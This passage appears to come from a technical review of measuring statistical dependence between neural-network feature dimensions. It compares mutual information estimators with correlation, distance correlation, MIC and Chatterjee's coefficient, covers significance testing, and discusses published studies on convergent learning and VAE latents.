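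### When one dimension determines another

The mixture estimator does not help when the MI is infinite, as it is whenever one continuous variable exactly determines another. Two copies of the same SAE latent have this relationship on the tokens where they fire, as do a neuron's values before and after a smooth, strictly increasing activation function.

An estimator still returns a finite number in these cases, but that number reflects the estimator's settings. If Y is an increasing function of X and each variable is divided into B equal-count bins, the plug-in estimate is exactly ln B, the highest value the grid allows. KSG likewise returns a value close to its upper limit for the sample size. A researcher can check for this in the binned estimate by repeatedly doubling the number of bins, with enough samples to keep the bias small. If each doubling raises the estimate by ln 2 (0.69 nats),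 the estimate reflects the resolution of the grid.

Most pairs of feature dimensions have finite MI, because many inputs share the same x but have different values of y. The MI between a network's input and one of its layers is a harder case, and it led to a long dispute about the information bottleneck. According to this theory, a good representation keeps the information in the input that predicts the label and discards the rest. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested it in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) on a network with 4,096 equally likely input patterns. They divided each neuron's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 and computed the MI between the input and each binned layer for 50 random initialisations. The binned MI declined over the long run of training, which the theory's supporters called compression.

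Saxe and colleagues challenged the theory in 2018. As *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) recounts, they built a deep linear network that generalised without compressing.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) argued in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that neither group had measured a change in MI. If the activation functions are strictly increasing, as tanh is, different inputs almost always produce different activations. The MI between 4,096 equally likely inputs and a layer therefore stays at ln 4,096 = 8.3 nats as the weights change during training. For a continuous input, the MI is infinite. When Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed the curves with smaller bins, the curves converged to 8.3 nats. A 2020 review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, calls estimating this MI in deterministic networks "problematic, if not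 futile".

The binned value still fell because of a real change, which Goldfeld and colleagues showed to be clustering. As training draws the activations for inputs of the same class together, more of them share a bin. They illustrate this with a single tanh neuron and the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3. Only the input 3 belongs to the second class. Without noise, the four outputs always differ and the MI is ln 4 = 1.39 nats. If the neuron pushes the first three outputs so close together that a little noise hides their differences, the MI between the input and the noisy output falls to 0.56 nats, the entropy of a three-to-one split.

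To make MI finite and meaningful, one study added Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, during both training and measurement. Small amounts of noise barely affected accuracy. A network that classified handwritten digits made 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 86 at 0.2. In these noisy networks, changes in MI tracked how tightly the activations clustered. The study's evidence also suggested that compression, meaning a fall in MI, may not cause generalisation.

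Because the noise is part of how such a network operates, the resulting MI describes the network. Other researchers add noise only when measuring MI, so the value depends on how much they add. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) lists other workarounds, including lower bounds and treating random data augmentation as the source of noise.

Hu and Príncipe (2026), in *A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis*, encountered the same problem in autoencoders. When they trained an estimator on the input X and the noise-free feature Y, the estimate grew without bound, so they measure the dependence between X and Y′, which is Y plus Gaussian noise of variance v. Their estimator writes the density ratio as a sum of products f(x)g(y), with two networks each supplying up to 2,000 non-negative functions. It avoids the shuffled pairs that MINE needs, and they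 find it more stable. Its values are not Shannon MI, because it bounds the average of the density ratio rather than of its logarithm.

The reported dependence of Y′ on X is exactly as strong as its dependence on Y. This must be true of any noise-free encoder, because the input X affects Y′ only through Y. The result is therefore a useful check on the estimator, but it is not evidence about the feature.

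The choice of v matters more. Hu and Príncipe use 10⁻⁴ in their main experiments, but suggest that the implicit noise in an ordinary autoencoder could be as low as 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹. For a single continuous feature, lowering v from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ would add 4.6 nats to the Shannon MI, as would multiplying the feature by 100 with v fixed. MI with added noise is therefore not invariant to rescaling, and its values are comparable only between features on the same scale with the same v.

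### Heavy tails and outlier dimensions

Transformers often have a few outlier dimensions, which are coordinates of the residual stream with far larger activations than the rest, sometimes only on particular tokens. A handful of these large values can badly distort both the correlation and a binned MI estimate.

Suppose two dimensions are jointly Gaussian across 10,000 tokens, with standard deviations of 1 and ρ = 0.5, except on 10 tokens where both equal 1,000. The true MI is 0.152 nats, barely above the 0.144 of the ordinary tokens, but the correlation rises to 0.9995 because those 10 tokens account for nearly all the variance. A Gaussian pair with that correlation would have an MI of 3.45 nats, so the raw excess is −3.30 nats.

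Equal-width bins fail on the same data. With 40 bins between the smallest and largest values, each bin is about 25 wide, so all the ordinary tokens fall in one bin. The plug-in estimate is 0.008 nats, which reflects only whether a token is ordinary or one of the 10.

If the huge values occur in X alone, the correlation falls to 0.016. The true MI is still 0.144 nats, and the excess is also 0.144 nats, even though the relationship among the ordinary tokens is linear. Ten tokens in 10,000 can therefore produce a raw excess of −3.30 nats if they have huge values in both dimensions, or 0.144 nats if they have them in only one.

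The simplest remedy is clipping, which replaces every value beyond a threshold with the threshold. Clipping the first example at 5 lowers the correlation to 0.51 and the raw excess almost to zero. Like ReLU, clipping merges different values, so it can lower the MI. The threshold is also arbitrary, and clipping many values creates a second spike of tied values, like the one at zero.

Equal-count bins don't need a threshold. With 40 bins of 250 tokens, the 10 extreme tokens share the top bin with 240 ordinary ones, and the other bins keep their resolution. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applies this idea to the information-bottleneck dispute. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so fixed bins have no natural range. The paper finds that fixed bins consistently understate compression compared with bins that adapt to the activations. But equal-count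 bins can't split ties, so if a latent is zero on 90% of tokens, the zeros need their own bin and only the active values can be divided evenly.

Rank transforms keep the full ordering of the values and suit KSG better than binning does. Gaussianisation turns the largest of 10,000 activations into a score of about 3.7, whether it was originally 5 or 1,000. In the first example, the correlation of the scores is again about 0.51. Rank transforms also help KSG because merely standardising a dimension with a few huge values squeezes its ordinary values together, which makes the neighbourhoods too coarse in that direction.

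Heavy tails make MI harder to estimate even without such extreme values. In the tests by Foresti and colleagues with 10,000 samples and a true MI of 1 nat, KSG's average error was 0.08 nats for Student distributions and 0.01 for Gaussian ones, while InfoNCE's errors were 0.11 and 0.02.

None of these transformations removes the dependence that arises when two dimensions have their huge values on the same tokens. If those tokens are easy to identify, such as the first token of every text, a researcher can report the MI with and without them.

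### Ties from low-precision storage

Computers store activations with limited precision. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has only 128 values from 1 up to 2, so ties also occur far from zero.

Rounding causes more trouble in larger samples. For two independent standard Gaussian dimensions, the third-nearest neighbour of a point near (1.5, 1.5) is about eight rounding steps away in a sample of 10,000, so rounding has little effect. In a sample of a million, it is typically one step away. KSG then counts only exact ties in each variable if it uses a strict inequality, or points at three adjacent values if it includes those at exactly that distance. The point contributes about +0.9 nats with the strict inequality and −1.3 with the inclusive one, when it should contribute nothing on average. The mixture estimator does not help, because the distance to the third neighbour is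 rarely zero.

Running the model and saving its activations in 32-bit precision removes most of these ties. If only rounded values are available, adding independent uniform noise one rounding step wide breaks the ties without changing the MI of the rounded values, because each rounded value can still be recovered from its noisy version. Exact zeros that mean "off" should stay at zero.

Rounding also makes every activation discrete, so the MI between a network's input and a layer is finite. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) notes that one could in theory compute this MI exactly, but that it would be largely uninformative at ordinary precision, since almost every input produces its own pattern of activations. The paper therefore studies networks that run at much lower precision, where different inputs share patterns and the exact MI can change during training.

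## Testing an excess against chance, and other measures of dependence

Because an estimate from a finite sample never equals the true value, a researcher who finds an excess of 0.02 nats needs to know whether chance alone could have produced it. The answer depends on the null hypothesis, which could be that the two feature dimensions are independent, or that they are dependent only in the way a Gaussian pair would be. Researchers often confuse the two, but rejecting independence doesn't establish an excess.

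### Shuffling tests independence

To test independence, the researcher shuffles the values of Y across tokens and leaves X alone. This keeps every recorded value, including exact zeros and outliers, but breaks the pairing. After S shuffles, let L be the number in which the estimated MI is at least as high as in the data. The p-value is

p = (L + 1)/(S + 1).

The added ones count the real data as one of the arrangements. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

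For binned data, a formula can replace the shuffles. *On the use of Mutual Information for Testing Independence* (Marinescu and Balcau, 2025) connects the plug-in estimate with the classical likelihood-ratio test, whose statistic is 2N times the estimate. If X and Y are independent and the cells are well filled, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with (B − 1)² degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution is also (B − 1)², which gives the bias of (B − 1)²/(2N) derived earlier. With 10 bins per variable and 10,000 samples, 95% of independent pairs give an estimate below 0.0052 nats.

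A Gaussian pair with a correlation of only 0.1 would average about 0.009 nats on the same grid, so the test would almost always reject independence, even though the pair's true excess is zero.

For two principal components, measured on the data used to compute them, the raw excess equals the MI. The shuffle test therefore does test for a raw excess in this special case, but not for a Gaussianised one.

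### Gaussian surrogates test the excess

To test for an excess, the researcher needs surrogate data with the same marginals and the same rank-based correlation as the real pair, but no other dependence.

1. Gaussianise both variables and compute the correlation ρ* of the normal scores.
2. Estimate the MI of the data and subtract I_G(ρ*) to get the Gaussianised excess.
3. Draw N pairs from a bivariate Gaussian with correlation ρ*.
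4. Map the simulated values back to the observed marginals. The smallest simulated x becomes the smallest recorded activation of X, and so on up. Do the same for Y.
5. Compute the excess of these surrogate pairs as in steps 1 and 2, using the same estimator with the same settings.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 S times and compute p = (L + 1)/(S + 1), where L is the number of surrogates with an excess at least as large as that of the data.

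Using the same estimator throughout means that its bias affects the data and the surrogates alike. If a 40-bin grid adds 0.076 nats to the estimate for two independent dimensions, it adds about the same to their surrogates, so the estimate for the data is not unusually high by comparison. Subtracting the average surrogate excess from the measured excess also gives a better estimate of the excess. Step 4 makes a difference if the estimator runs on raw activations with heavy tails, but not if it uses only ranks.

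Rejecting this null hypothesis means that no separate rescaling of X and Y would make the pair jointly Gaussian. The filled disc, a shared scale and a mixture of two groups would all fail the test in a large enough sample. The earlier straight line with uniform noise would also fail, because its noise is not Gaussian, so a small p-value is not evidence of a curve.

The test is also unreliable for SAE latents that are zero on most tokens. Scattering the tied zeros weakens ρ*, so the surrogates fire together less often than the real latents do. Running the test only on tokens where both latents are active avoids this.

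### Tokens from the same document

Both tests as described treat tokens as independent samples, but tokens from one document share a topic, a language and an author. For example, a dimension that responds to legal text may have high values throughout a contract and low values throughout a novel. A transformer's activations at one token also depend on the tokens before it.

Suppose X and Y are independent, but 30% of the variance of each comes from a level that all the tokens in a document share. The sample has 100 documents of 100 tokens each. The variance of the sample correlation is then about

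(1 + 99 × 0.3 × 0.3)/N = 9.9/N,

instead of 1/N. The 10,000 tokens are worth only about 1,000 independent ones. Shuffling individual tokens destroys the shared levels, so the shuffled correlations vary too little, and a test at the 5% level would reject independence about 53% of the time. Tests based on MI have the same problem.

The researcher can instead shuffle whole documents, pairing the X values of each document with the Y values of another and keeping the tokens in order. The shuffled data then vary as slowly within a document as the real data do. If the documents differ in length, the researcher can cut them into equal blocks. These should be longer than the stretch of text over which activations stay similar. If each block is swapped only with blocks from the same position in other documents, both dimensions can still have their outliers on the first token after shuffling, so the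 test measures dependence beyond the effect of position.

Gaussian surrogates need a different remedy because step 3 draws every pair independently. The simplest is to sample one token per document, so that 10,000 documents give 10,000 nearly independent pairs. Duplicate documents should be removed first. If every text appears twice, each token has an exact copy at distance zero, and KSG with k = 1 returns about 9.8 nats for 10,000 tokens even if the dimensions are independent.

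### Testing 294,528 pairs

If all 294,528 pairs of dimensions in a 768-dimensional residual stream were independent, a test at the 5% level would still produce about 14,700 false positives, and a plot of the most significant pairs would show only coincidences.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. A shuffle test needs at least 5.9 million shuffles per pair to reach a p-value that small.

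The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the rejected hypotheses, rather than the chance of any false positive. The researcher sorts the m p-values, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and counts the k pairs with the smallest p-values as discoveries. *Understanding the Performance of Deep Computer Vision Models*, which looks for features that predict a vision model's accuracy, uses this correction with 200 shuffles per pair of variables. Two hundred shuffles would be too few for 294,528 pairs, because the smallest possible p-value would be 1/201. The procedure would reject no hypotheses unless about 29,300 pairs reached that value, and chance alone would produce about 1,465.

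Gaussianising every dimension greatly reduces the computation needed for the shuffles. All continuous dimensions then have the same marginal, so if the tokens are independent, the researcher can use one large set of shuffled estimates for every pair. The null distribution for Gaussian surrogates also depends on ρ*, so the researcher needs a separate set for each of a range of correlations.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of an excess. In a sample of millions of tokens, even a negligible excess can be significant, so a researcher should report its size alongside the p-value.

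### Other measures of dependence

Several other measures respond to non-linear dependence, and some are much cheaper than MI.

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 or −1 for any relationship that always rises or always falls, but can be zero when the relationship changes direction.

Distance correlation compares pairs of tokens. If X and Y are dependent, the distance between two tokens in X carries some information about their distance in Y. Let (X′, Y′) and (X″, Y″) be independent copies of (X, Y). The squared distance covariance is

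dCov²(X, Y) = E[|X − X′||Y − Y′|] + E|X − X′| E|Y − Y′| − 2E[|X − X′||Y − Y″|].

The distance correlation is the square root of dCov²(X, Y) / √(dCov²(X, X) dCov²(Y, Y)), where dCov² is the squared distance covariance. It lies between 0 and 1. If both variables have finite means, it is zero only when they are independent.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) has the same formula with similarities in place of distances. The similarity is often the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/(2σ²)). With this kernel, HSIC is zero only under independence, but its size depends on the width σ. If σ is very large, HSIC is nearly proportional to the squared covariance and is close to zero for a symmetric parabola.

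The maximal information coefficient (MIC) starts from binned MI. For every grid with fewer than a set number of cells, often N^0.6, it divides the plug-in MI by the logarithm of the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. MIC is the largest of these values and lies between 0 and 1.

Chatterjee's coefficient measures how well X determines Y. If there are no ties, the researcher sorts the tokens by X and writes down the ranks r₁, r₂, …, r_N of their Y values. The coefficient is

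ξ = 1 − 3 Σ|r_{i+1} − r_i| / (N² − 1).

For the five points in the KSG example, the ranks of Y in order of increasing X are 2, 1, 4, 5 and 3. The absolute differences between consecutive ranks add up to 7, so ξ = 1 − 21/24 = 0.125. Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, proposed ξ as a simple measure whose large-sample limit is 0 only if X and Y are independent and 1 only if Y is a function of X. *A Circular Chatterjee's Correlation Coefficient* (2026) proves that a version for angles has the same two properties.

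Intrinsic-dimension correlation counts how many coordinates are needed to describe the data. Basile, Acevedo and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation*, define it as

(d_X + d_Y − d_XY) / max(d_X, d_Y),

where d_X and d_Y are the intrinsic dimensions of X and Y, and d_XY is that of the two together. They estimate each dimension from the distances to a point's two nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on a plane and 2^(−d) in d dimensions.

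The table gives the values that these measures approach with unlimited data. For the parabola, X is uniform on [−1, 1] and Y = X².

| Measure | Parabola | Noise-free circle | Shared scale (Cauchy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.20 | Undefined |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernel | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| MIC | 1 | 1 | At most 0.32 |
| Chatterjee's coefficient, X to Y | 1 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
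| Intrinsic-dimension correlation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MI in nats | Infinite | Infinite | 0.224 |

Distance correlation is undefined in the Cauchy case because the means don't exist, and it is low even when the shared scale is less extreme. For example, multiplying two independent standard Gaussians by the same random factor, either 1 or 3, gives a distance correlation of 0.11.

Chatterjee's coefficient depends on direction. For the parabola it is 1 from X to Y but 0.25 from Y to X, because Y does not determine the sign of X. The coefficient also falls quickly as noise increases. *A family of Chatterjee's correlation coefficients and their properties* (2024) reports that, in simulations with 2,000 points, a closely related coefficient averaged 0.997 without noise, 0.680 at a noise level of 0.1 and 0.143 at 0.5.

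A test based on Chatterjee's coefficient can also miss a perfect relationship. Bücher and Dette (2024), in *On the lack of weak continuity of Chatterjee's correlation coefficient*, show that such tests have trivial power against some alternatives for which the true coefficient is 1, meaning that they reject independence no more often than they would if the variables were independent. For example, if we cut the plot of a straight line into many narrow vertical strips and rearrange them, Y is still a function of X, but a sample too small to resolve the strips looks like points scattered evenly over a square.

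Intrinsic-dimension correlation is zero for a shared scale, for the disc, and even for a Gaussian pair with ρ = 0.9, because the points still fill a two-dimensional region. In theory, it detects only relationships tight enough to remove a dimension. In a finite sample, a thin band can still look one-dimensional if it is narrower than the typical distance between neighbouring points.

### The dispute over the maximal information coefficient

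A team led by David and Yakir Reshef introduced the maximal information coefficient (MIC) in *Science* in 2011. They wanted a measure that would "give similar scores to equally noisy relationships of different types", a property they called equitability. This would help anyone screening a huge number of possible associations. As *A practical tool for maximal information coefficient analysis* explains, they don't know the form of the associations in advance and would like to rank them by strength.

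In *Comment on "Detecting Novel Associations In Large Data Sets"* (2014), Noah Simon and Robert Tibshirani objected that MIC often fails to detect dependence. They measured its power, the probability that a test detects a dependence that exists, in 500 simulations of eight relationships at various noise levels. MIC had less power than distance correlation on every relationship except a high-frequency sine wave, and less than Pearson's correlation in some cases, including the straight line.

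They also warned that MIC would produce too many false positives in large searches. Low power makes a larger share of a test's discoveries false, although it doesn't raise the false-positive rate. Suppose 1,000 of the 294,528 pairs are truly dependent. A test at the 5% level would then yield about 14,700 false positives among the rest, and the share of discoveries that are real would be 5% with 80% power and 1.3% with 20% power.

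Kinney and Atwal (2013), in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*, proved that no useful measure of dependence can be equitable. They took equitability to mean that for any relationship Y = f(X) + noise, the measure depends only on the squared correlation between f(X) and Y. If Y = X + noise, we can also write Y = h(X) + (Y − h(X)) for any invertible h and call the last term noise. The squared correlation between h(X) and Y changes with h while the data stay the same, so the measure would have to be constant. The proof relies on a very broad definition of noise, since Y − h(X) can itself include a non-linear function of X.

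*Theoretical Foundations of Equitability and the Maximal Information Coefficient* (2014), a reply from MIC's developers, says they had never claimed perfect equitability, only that MIC came closer to it than the alternatives. The proof does not refute that weaker claim, which depends on simulations. Kinney and Atwal argued that the original simulations were misleading because they used at most 1,000 points and estimated MI by KSG with k = 6. With 5,000 points and k = 1, the MI estimates tracked the noise closely, whereas MIC favoured monotonic relationships. Computing MIC also took them about 600 times as long as estimating MI by KSG.

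MIC can be insensitive to noise. If half the points lie in one quadrant of a two-by-two grid and half in the opposite quadrant, MIC is 1 however the points are scattered within the quadrants. A noise-free line therefore has the same MIC as two square clouds, although the line's MI is infinite and the clouds' MI is 1 bit.

In the published version of the paper, Kinney and Atwal (2014) added power tests with 320 points:

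| Statistic | Straight line | Parabola, sine wave, circle and checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Pearson correlation | Best | Almost no power |
| Distance correlation | Close to the best | Substantial power, except on the checkerboard |
| KSG, k = 20 | Clearly weaker | Best or nearly best |
| MIC | Low power | Low power, except on the sine wave |

KSG's power increased with k, although larger values of k made it less equitable. A test needs an estimate that varies little, and bias does no harm if estimates from the shuffled data are biased by the same amount. A researcher could therefore use a large k to detect dependence and a small one to measure it. Kinney and Atwal also warned that straight lines are probably more common in real data than the other four shapes, so distance correlation may do better than KSG in practice.

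MIC's developers, Reshef, Reshef and colleagues, accepted that its low power was a weakness. But in *Equitability Analysis of the Maximal Information Coefficient, with Comparisons* (2013), they argue that equitability matters when the aim is to find a small set of the strongest relationships rather than every non-zero one. They later developed a related statistic, TIC_e, for testing independence. *Measuring dependence powerfully and equitably* (2015) reports that, on the eight relationships Simon and Tibshirani had used, TIC_e had more power than distance correlation on five and similar power on the other three. *An Empirical Study of Leading Measures of Dependence* (2015) found that tuning also improved MIC's power substantially, and that distance correlation and HSIC were better on straight lines but worse on most other shapes. *The Generalized Mean Information Coefficient* (2013) presents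 a separate modification of MIC that has more power than the original, but generally slightly less than distance correlation.

The later results weaken the case against grid-based statistics in general, but not the case against the original MIC as a test of independence. For feature dimensions, where tens of thousands of samples are easy to collect, there is little reason to prefer MIC to the MI estimate it is built on.

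### Intrinsic dimension in network representations

Basile and colleagues developed the intrinsic-dimension correlation to compare whole representations with hundreds of dimensions, but they first tried it on pairs of scalars. For 5,000 points on a spiral, the squared Pearson correlation was 0.01, the distance correlation was 0.02 and the intrinsic-dimension correlation was 0.98.

Intrinsic-dimension correlation averaged 0.87 between different networks' representations of the same 30,000 ImageNet photographs, while distance correlation averaged 0.50. The gap was wider between image networks and text networks. On news photographs and their captions, intrinsic-dimension correlation averaged 0.66 over all pairs of networks. The other measures averaged between 0.25 and 0.29, and were high only between networks of the same kind.

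The choice of shuffle determines which dependence is tested. In another experiment, Basile and colleagues paired each photograph's representation with that of a random photograph of the same class, such as another picture of the same breed of dog. This keeps the dependence due to class and removes the rest. Intrinsic-dimension correlation averaged 0.62, and every p-value was the lowest possible with 100 shuffles. They took the correlations to mean that classification uses between 50% and 75% of the features.

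That reading is too generous, because the coefficient still averaged 0.17, and reached 0.39 for one network, when all the values were shuffled regardless of class. The p-values were high. The measure is therefore hard to interpret without a shuffle test. The coefficient can also be too low. When four variables were exact functions of another four, the true value was 1, but the coefficient was 0.67 for Gaussian data and 0.92 for uniform data.

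A high value does not show that a network has learned anything either, because the final activations are a function of the input even before training. In an untrained network with 15 layers, the correlation between input images and final activations stayed above 0.75 even with ReLU, while the other measures fell below 0.5.

### When mutual information is worth the cost

A researcher who only wants to know whether two dimensions are dependent rarely needs MI. Distance correlation with document-level shuffling is enough for a few pairs, and Pearson's correlation is better if the relationship is probably linear. Kinney and Atwal likewise recommend the squared correlation over MI estimates when data are scarce and the noise is roughly Gaussian.

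A good first step for all 294,528 pairs is to subtract each dimension's mean and correlate the squared activations. This takes one matrix multiplication, whereas KSG takes about 20 hours. The correlation between X² and Y² is −1 for the noise-free circle, −0.33 for the filled disc and 0.16 for the pair of Gaussians with a common factor of 1 or 3. Its sign separates two kinds of dependence that MI does not distinguish. Correlating X² with Y also detects the parabola. If the tails are heavy, ranks of the magnitudes are safer than squares.

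MI is the better choice when the amount of dependence matters, for example to separate the contribution of firing from that of magnitude, or to count the bits wasted by encoding two latents separately. It is also the only one of these measures that can be compared directly with the Gaussian value. But it takes far more computation, so a sensible approach is to screen all the pairs with a faster measure, then run KSG with Gaussian surrogates on the pairs that stand out. Including a random sample of the other pairs helps catch shapes that the screening misses, such as a checkerboard.

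## Comparisons of the two measures on neurons and autoencoder latents

Few studies have measured both correlation and MI on the same feature dimensions, and those that did mostly reached the same conclusion with both. But they used MI to check a ranking or a trend, which a moderate amount of dependence beyond what correlation captures would rarely change. The clearest disagreements between the two measures come from artificial data, where the researchers built in dependence that correlation misses.

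### Matching neurons across networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues made an early comparison in *Convergent Learning* (2015), years before researchers applied SAEs to language models. They asked whether networks that start from different random weights learn the same features. They trained four copies of a network modelled on AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Each classified about 59% of the validation images correctly.

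The network's first five layers are convolutional, so each unit applies the same small filter at every position in the image. One sample of a unit's activation therefore comes from a random position in a random image. Li and colleagues correlated every unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another, then paired them in two ways. Semi-matching pairs each unit with its most correlated counterpart, which several units may share. Matching gives each unit a different partner, chosen to maximise the sum of the correlations.

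In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst had correlations of about 0.3. The share of units with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

Because correlation can miss some kinds of dependence, Li and colleagues repeated the matching with MI. They used 60,000 samples and bins that each held 5% of a unit's values, plus an extra bin for activations at or near zero. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same. They concluded that correlation was adequate and that MI would not qualitatively change their findings.

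However, a best-match test can miss a lot of non-linear dependence. Suppose a unit has a correlation of 0.95 with one candidate and 0.6 with another. If both pairs are Gaussian, their MI values are 1.16 and 0.22 nats. To become the best match, the weaker candidate would need an excess of more than 0.94 nats, over six times that of the filled disc. An equal excess in both pairs would not change the ranking. Even the one pair that dropped out of the top eight may have kept the same partner and only fallen to ninth place.

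The first layer is also unlikely to contain non-linear relationships. Each unit there computes a weighted sum of pixel values and applies ReLU, so units with similar filters have similar activations. Li and colleagues show MI matches for only the first two layers. The fourth layer would have been a better test, because a unit with no correlated counterpart might still have a non-linearly related one.

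The MI estimates were precise enough to measure an excess over the Gaussian value directly, since the bias under independence is about 0.003 nats with at most 21 bins per unit. Subtracting the Gaussian value from the MI of each of the 9,216 first-layer pairs would have shown how much dependence correlation missed. However, ReLU produces many zeros, so firing and magnitude would have required separate estimates.

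Comparing units in pairs also misses relationships that involve several units. Li and colleagues therefore trained a sparse linear model to predict each unit in one network from the units in another. It needed an average of 4.7 units per prediction in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the other three layers, the predictions were poor even when the model could use every unit, so Li and colleagues suggested trying non-linear models there. Basile and colleagues later proposed an intrinsic-dimension correlation that can detect non-linear dependence spread over many units, but it doesn't identify the units involved.

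### Latents of variational autoencoders

Research on variational autoencoders (VAEs) provides a much larger comparison. A VAE encodes each input as a probability distribution instead of a single point. For latent i, the encoder outputs a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i, and the decoder receives the sampled value

z_i = μ_i + σ_i ε_i,

where ε_i is standard Gaussian noise. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises encodings that stray from a fixed distribution called the prior, usually a set of independent standard Gaussians. Many researchers hoped that a stronger penalty would produce disentangled latents, each of which follows a single property of the input, such as colour or position.

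Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 12,000 VAEs with six methods on seven datasets. They measured dependence among each model's ten latents by total correlation, which is the sum of the latents' entropies minus their joint entropy. They computed it from a fitted Gaussian, for which it equals

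−½ ln det R,

where R is the matrix of correlations between latents. With only two latents, this is I_G(ρ), so the measure responds to correlation alone.

As the penalty increased, the total correlation of the sampled values generally fell, while that of the means, which researchers normally use as the representation, generally rose. Average MI between pairs of latents showed "largely the same pattern", so replacing a correlation-based measure with MI did not change the conclusion.

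An excess could be present at every penalty strength without reversing either trend, so agreement between the trends does not rule one out. One of the six methods, DIP-VAE-I, trains the means to be uncorrelated, so their total correlation stayed low throughout. As with principal components, that low value is not evidence of independence, and only MI could show whether the means were still dependent.

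Noise can make the sampled values much less dependent than the means. Suppose μ₁ has a standard Gaussian distribution and is sampled with negligible noise, while μ₂ = 0.01μ₁ is sampled with noise of standard deviation 1. The two means have a correlation of 1 and infinite MI. The sampled values have a correlation of about 0.01 and an MI of about 0.00005 nats.

*Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) calls latents like the second passive, meaning that the mean hardly varies and the noise has a standard deviation close to 1. Clapham and colleagues found that adding passive latents to a classifier's inputs improved it slightly but consistently once they had normalised the scales. These latents therefore contain a little usable information, even though the noise hides it.

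Noise also makes low MI between latents a poor training goal. Do and Tran (2019) point out in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* that two latents of pure noise are independent and so get the best possible score. Their proposed measure, MISJED, adds the entropies of the two sampled latents and subtracts the joint entropy of their means. It is small only if the latents are independent of each other and informative about the input.

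### GMM-MI: fitting a mixture of Gaussians

If MI between latents is close to zero, a researcher needs an error estimate as well as a value. Piras, Peiris and colleagues (2023), in *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability*, developed GMM-MI to provide both. It models the joint density as a weighted sum of c Gaussians,

p(x, y) = Σ w_i N(x, y | μ_i, Σ_i),

where w_i, μ_i and Σ_i are the weight, mean and covariance matrix of component i. The marginals are also mixtures of Gaussians, so all the densities in the definition of MI follow from one fit. The procedure is:

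1. Start with one component. Fit the mixture from several random starting points.
2. Use cross-validation to score each fit. Split the data into parts, fit the mixture to all but one of them, and compute the log-likelihood of the part left out. Repeat for every part and average the results.
3. Add a component and repeat, until the best average score improves by less than a set threshold. Keep the number of components from before the last addition.
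4. Make about 100 bootstrap samples, each containing N pairs drawn at random from the data with replacement, and fit the chosen number of components to each.
5. For each fit, draw a large number of points from the fitted mixture and average ln[p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y))] over them.
6. Report the mean and standard deviation of the resulting MI values.

With one component, the GMM-MI estimate equals the mutual information of a bivariate Gaussian with the sample correlation. GMM-MI can therefore give a raw excess over this value only if cross-validation supports at least one more component. The extra component may describe skewed marginals rather than the dependence, so Gaussianising the variables first makes the comparison with correlation clearer. A Gaussian mixture fits clusters well but needs many components to fit a thin curve, such as a nearly noise-free circle.

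Piras and colleagues first tested GMM-MI on 200 samples from three families of distributions with known MI. Its estimates agreed with the true values and took about a second. KSG with k = 1 was faster but biased in some cases, such as Gaussian pairs with correlations near ±0.4. MINE was slower and more variable.

They then drew 500 datasets at each sample size (200, 2,000 and 20,000) from a Gaussian pair with ρ = 0.6. The average error was well below the reported standard deviation and approached zero as the sample grew, while the standard deviation shrank in proportion to 1/√N. Replacing y with y + 0.5y³ or ln(y + 5.5) did not change these results, as expected, since MI is invariant under invertible transformations of either variable.

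Bootstrapping is risky with KSG because sampling with replacement duplicates some points, which inflates the estimate just as duplicate documents do. On bootstrap samples of 200 Gaussian pairs with ρ = 0.6, the KSG estimate was about four times too high. GMM-MI did not have this bias because a few smooth components cannot fit individual duplicates.

Piras and colleagues then used GMM-MI to test for disentanglement in a VAE with six latents. They trained it on 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 artificial images that vary in shape, scale, orientation and the colours of the floor, wall and object. Each combination of these six factors appears exactly once, so the factors are independent, and any dependence between latents must come from the encoder. The same can't be assumed for ordinary text, where topics and styles occur together.

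On held-out images, the MI between sampled latents was below 0.0001 nats for every pair except z₂ and z₄, which had an MI of 0.04 ± 0.01 nats. Both of these latents contained information about scale and shape. A Gaussian pair would need a correlation of 0.28 to reach 0.04 nats. Piras and colleagues report the MI without the correlation, so it is unclear whether correlation would have singled out the same pair.

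Their second model compressed simulated dark-matter halos, the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form, into three latents. They called these independent because the MI between each pair was of the order of 0.01 nats. For Gaussian variables, that MI corresponds to a correlation of 0.14, which would be easy to distinguish from zero with the full set of 4,332 halos, so "nearly independent" would be more accurate.

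### Mutual information with an outside variable

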